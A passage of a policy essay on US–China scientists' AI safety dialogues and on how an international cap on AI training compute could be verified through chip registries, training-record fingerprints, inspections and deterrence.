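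The signatories singled out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. In the English version, they recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese translation they recommend that states commit to working *together* on prevention.

The London demands are more practical and more modest than the earlier ones. At Venice, the scientists wanted a long-term international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. The London statement proposes no such regime and no red lines, and it mentions loss of control only as a later risk the world should prepare for. A supporter of a race with China could accept most of it, since protecting American power stations does not require trusting the Chinese government. Delayed releases would be harder to agree on. They would be a heavy burden on Chinese companies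 such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released major models with open weights, and an American developer would worry about a Chinese rival that did not wait.

### Influence on officials

The dialogues have reached senior people in China. On July 24, 2025, during the Shanghai meeting, the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed three of the statements. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records the meeting. Chen belongs to the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology that week. But Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of the two meetings omit which AI risks Hinton and the officials discussed.

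The organizers claim influence as well as access. After the Beijing meeting, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement, without naming any of them. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the series, said in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues in writing policies and regulations, but he gave no example. There is firmer evidence that international officials know of the statements. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing ones in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), though the citations don't show that the statements affected policy.

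Resemblances are easier to find. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On May 14, less than a month after the London meeting, Bessent announced a protocol to keep dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors, according to X-Risk Daily. In July, the host of a large AI conference in Shanghai warned of threats to critical infrastructure and urged developers to add guardrails to their models, according to the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026).

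Both announcements would fit in the London statement, but officials could have reached the same conclusions by watching what the models could do. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss a separate US–China Track II dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), and they too describe shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks.

### The value of unofficial talks

The signatories already take the danger seriously, so they are not a fair sample of AI researchers in either country. Three of the 32 in Shanghai worked for the Safe AI Forum itself. Another, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued in The Wire China that China was not racing towards AGI, so his article and the Shanghai statement are not fully independent evidence of what China wants. This selection matters little for drafting good rules, which requires expertise, but it makes the statements much weaker evidence that China would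 accept limits. Even a company's signature is weak evidence. Zhipu's chief executive endorsed the Beijing red lines, and the company has continued to pursue AGI.

Chinese participants also have less freedom than their Western colleagues to contradict their government in public. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not address export controls or military uses of AI, two subjects on which Chinese signatories would find it hard to depart from Beijing's position. These omissions therefore reveal little about the signatories' views. Their endorsements are more informative because of this constraint. Fu Ying and the staff of a state-affiliated institute would probably not have endorsed verifiable red lines if Beijing had strongly objected. That suggests official tolerance but not a commitment, since Beijing loses nothing by tolerating a statement it can later ignore.

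Western signatories may have less influence on their governments than the Chinese signatories have on theirs. The Trump administration has rejected central international governance of AI, while the scientists who met in Venice wanted an international body to oversee safety rules.

Supporters of the dialogues cite the Cold War as a precedent. The Venice signatories argued that trusted methods of verification had allowed rival states to make agreements before and could do so again. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the scientists' conferences on nuclear weapons that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so it is hardly neutral. The comparison is imperfect because governments ran the nuclear programs, while private companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI. Few leaders of those companies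 have signed the IDAIS statements.

Some people in the field are impatient with consensus. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University sees, in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), a "profound paradox" behind the apparent agreement on shared risks that experts reach at "conference after conference".

The scientists who sign the dialogues' statements control neither government, so their signatures do little to build trust between the two. The dialogues are more useful for working out terms that officials have left vague, such as which incidents justify using the incident channel. The scientists have discussed early-warning thresholds and incident reporting since 2024. They have not put numbers on the thresholds, but they could offer officials a draft that either government could adopt without admitting where it came from.

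## How an agreement could be verified

If the United States and China agreed not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, each government would have to show that nobody on its territory had exceeded that limit since the agreement began. The number of operations used to train a model, called its training compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The inspections, measurements and records each side uses to check the other are together called a verification regime.

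Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors must check both that the computing a country declares is what the country claims it is, and that the country has no other large-scale computing. A country could cheat by getting past either check. Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would provide either one. The incident channel relies on each government to report honestly, and the scientists who met in Venice could only ask for research into verification.

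### Why the proposals count chips

Baker and colleagues base their verification scheme on AI chips, which are much harder to hide than software and have fewer uses than electricity. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and the code that trains it is even smaller. Electricity is easier to measure, but a data center may use it for video or banking as well as AI. Frontier training takes thousands of AI chips running for months. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or less, the kind that efficient AI training requires.

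*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed tracking every advanced chip, having each chip store traces of its work, and checking those traces against the developer's account of what it trained. Much of the later work builds on this paper. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

### From the factory to the training record

Monitors at each factory would count the chips and enter them in a registry of serial numbers and owners. Owners would report resales and breakages. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips in the data center, or at a neutral site if the owner did not want inspectors in the building.

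A trusted server can also test a chip's location from a distance by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this technique as non-invasive, unlike on-site inspection, but less established. The paper is about enforcing American export controls, and it recommends using them to test methods that an international agreement could use later.

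Shavit's design is meant to show what a chip has been doing, which its location alone cannot. The chip's built-in software pauses at random moments and takes a fingerprint of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights did, but it can't be used to work out the weights. The developer keeps a full training record, including the data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the weights from various stages.

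Inspectors choose a few stretches of that record and run them again on computers that both sides trust. If they start from one saved copy of the model and get a result close to the next, the record is probably genuine. They can then match the record to the chip's fingerprint and determine the size of the training run. Small hardware errors prevent the rerun from matching the record exactly, which leaves room for forgery. Researchers have fooled early versions of the test, and Shavit left a secure version as an unsolved problem.

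Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 10,000 of the world's 10 million AI chips took part in a forbidden run and all of them hold a fingerprint from it, a random sample of about 2,300 chips has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Shavit's estimate, which allows for faster chips and smaller runs, is that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The estimate leaves out the cost of the trusted computers and the new chip features, which would probably be far higher than the cost of the inspectors.

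A 90 percent chance of detecting cheating would be more than enough for the two-player example, in which each side had to be two-thirds sure that the other was complying. A government that began with even odds would reach two-thirds after a clean inspection, even if inspections caught only half of all cheats. But detecting a violation 30 days after a training run ends may be too late if a short lead is decisive. Shavit proposes setting the threshold that alerts inspectors well below the legal limit, which would require more inspections.

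### What is ready

Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organization RAND, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent layers of verification. They considered only computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip signs a record of what it has computed | Some features exist, but researchers have often broken similar ones |
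| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | Unsolved technical problems and wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon; depends on the loyalty of those involved |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon; depends on how well staff can lie |
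| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Already in use; reliability unclear |

The technical layers will probably remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. If the features in existing chips prove insecure, owners may have to replace the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid that expense, but a precise system could need one for every chip.

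Verification methods that rely on people are closest to ready because large groups have trouble keeping secrets. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink those numbers. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a secret project may need fewer people who could expose it.

Work in 2026 has filled some of the technical gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitor where a whole cluster of chips connects to the outside world, so that inspectors would not need a device on every chip. It does not address undeclared sites. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, compares methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and concludes that practical arrangements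 still need research and testing. The Safe AI Forum published it on November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28 to support tools for pacing AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

### A draft treaty

Activists and researchers have already drafted treaties, although the tools to verify them are not ready. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The draft would ban all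 training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and other countries would be persuaded or pressured to join.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The chip limit would therefore help enforce the ban effectively, but it would be much less effective at enforcing the lower threshold, which the same chips would pass in 18 days.

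DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty's strict limits would prohibit training an equivalent model in the same way. Countries could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist.

The treaty's threshold is also far below the scale that Baker and colleagues thought inspectors could monitor without intruding on smaller users. At the same chip speed, 3,000 chips running for three months perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's threshold. The treaty therefore needs inspectors in many more places.

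### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Any fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. If 10,000 chips each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they perform 4×10¹⁸ a second together, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes them 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The research institute Epoch AI derives such figures by separating the gains in frontier models due to more computing from those due to better software. After two years at that rate, a developer could reach the same capability with one thirty-sixth of the operations, or about 2.8×10²⁴, which would not violate a limit of 10²⁵. The same 10,000 chips would finish in about 8 days. A developer trying to avoid detection could instead use 280 chips for 290 days, and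 inspectors would have to sample about 83,000 chips instead of 2,300 to have the same chance of finding one of them.

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold gains a year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fall below the 10²⁴-operation threshold of their proposed ban in about four years. With sixfold gains, it would take a little over two and a half years.

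In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations set at the start of the year would not have restricted most of Anthropic's releases, including some that advanced the frontier.

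backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. By his guess, matching one of Anthropic's best models would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. If he is right, the most dangerous training remains visible for now, but his guess also assumes that those methods had cut the requirement to a third within about a year.

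Proponents have several answers, the simplest of which is to lower the threshold. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company had since June recommended using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for domestic regulation and also considering what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research. But a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of gains at sixfold a year, and each cut brings more data centers under inspection.

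Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to monitor through interviews and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that software could also scan the prompts and outputs of AI systems on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research, though this would miss research on secret chips. Restricting research would keep the threshold effective for longer, but it would greatly reduce scientific freedom and privacy.

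Others would measure something besides compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but noted that this score does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of AI research that AI performs, and commits the company to giving outside evaluators access to its systems. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they require far more access than counting chips does, and Beijing and Washington would each have to grant that access to a rival.

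Baker and colleagues accept that no regime could block a given capability forever. They would use verification to ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and can prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. This is the most realistic approach, but it would provide only a few years of delay and warning, not a halt of several decades.

### Hidden chips and Chinese factories

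A small gap in the registry could matter a great deal. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023, by one estimate. If 40,000 chips, or 1 percent of that number, went missing and were as fast as those in the example, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. Scher and colleagues insist on finding chips that companies bought before any agreement, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden rather than on their share of the total.

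Hiding that many chips in one place would be difficult. They would draw about 50 megawatts, and any of the builders, equipment suppliers and operators involved might talk. Satellites and suppliers' records could also provide clues. But after two years of sixfold gains, about 1,100 chips could do the same job in the same time and would fit in an ordinary building. By then, finding a secret site would depend mostly on informants.

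Chips that Chinese companies design and make at home are harder to track because Washington has no sales records for them, whereas American companies know where they sold theirs. Shavit proposes monitoring key machines in every advanced factory by video, and finding new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. Tracking those sales would help less if China learned to make the equipment itself. A workable agreement would thus require Beijing to let monitors into its chip plants, and a refusal would be a good reason for Washington not to sign.

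Each side would also distrust the other's chips. A Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a record signed by an Nvidia processor, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about one signed by a Huawei processor. Taps and sensors help because the two countries could design them jointly and take apart random samples.

### Inspection as a cover for spying

AI laboratories have unusually valuable secrets. A stolen set of weights would give a rival the finished model, and a verification device attached to thousands of chips could be used for sabotage. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control fails when inspection exposes too much, and their argument applies strongly to AI.

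The main proposal would let inspectors test a developer's data and model weights without seeing them. The developer would load both into a computer cut off from outside networks. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computer, while the developer's side would control everything that left the room. The only output might be "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a related technique with Anthropic, using security features in chips to run confidential tests, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

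A list of data centers is less sensitive than what runs inside them. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and both have long known how to escort inspectors. Counting chips could therefore begin well before re-running training records, which would require each country to trust a machine with its best model.

### The nuclear comparison

Shavit's proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and IAEA inspectors check which a country is using them for. AI chips pose a similar problem, since the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

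But that treaty mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would require the two strongest powers to inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did under the START treaties, when Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles. Missiles are large, belong to governments and have a single use, whereas AI chips number in the millions and private companies use them for ordinary business.

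A country could also gain more by hiding a training run than by hiding a missile, because it could copy the resulting model without limit. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability has also been falling sixfold a year, while the uranium needed for a bomb has not. The nuclear record does support using several verification methods at once. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors.

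### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction instead of a treaty. They expect that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centers. Fear of sabotage would restrain every state, much as fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers.

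Deterrence should appeal to hawks because it requires neither an agreement with China nor inspectors in American laboratories. But each government would still need to know what the other is training. A saboteur must find the data center, and the shrinking run in the example would be as hard to attack as to inspect. Each side would also have to guess which projects the other would consider intolerable. Rendall and colleagues doubted that leaders would risk war over activity that looks harmless, and their threats would deter little if they seemed unlikely to carry them out.

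In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes threatening to restrict trade with China instead of threatening its data centers. He thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also allows coercion. Governments would first sanction violators, and could disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed. The main difference from pure deterrence is that a government with treaty rights could demand to inspect a suspicious site before deciding whether to attack it.
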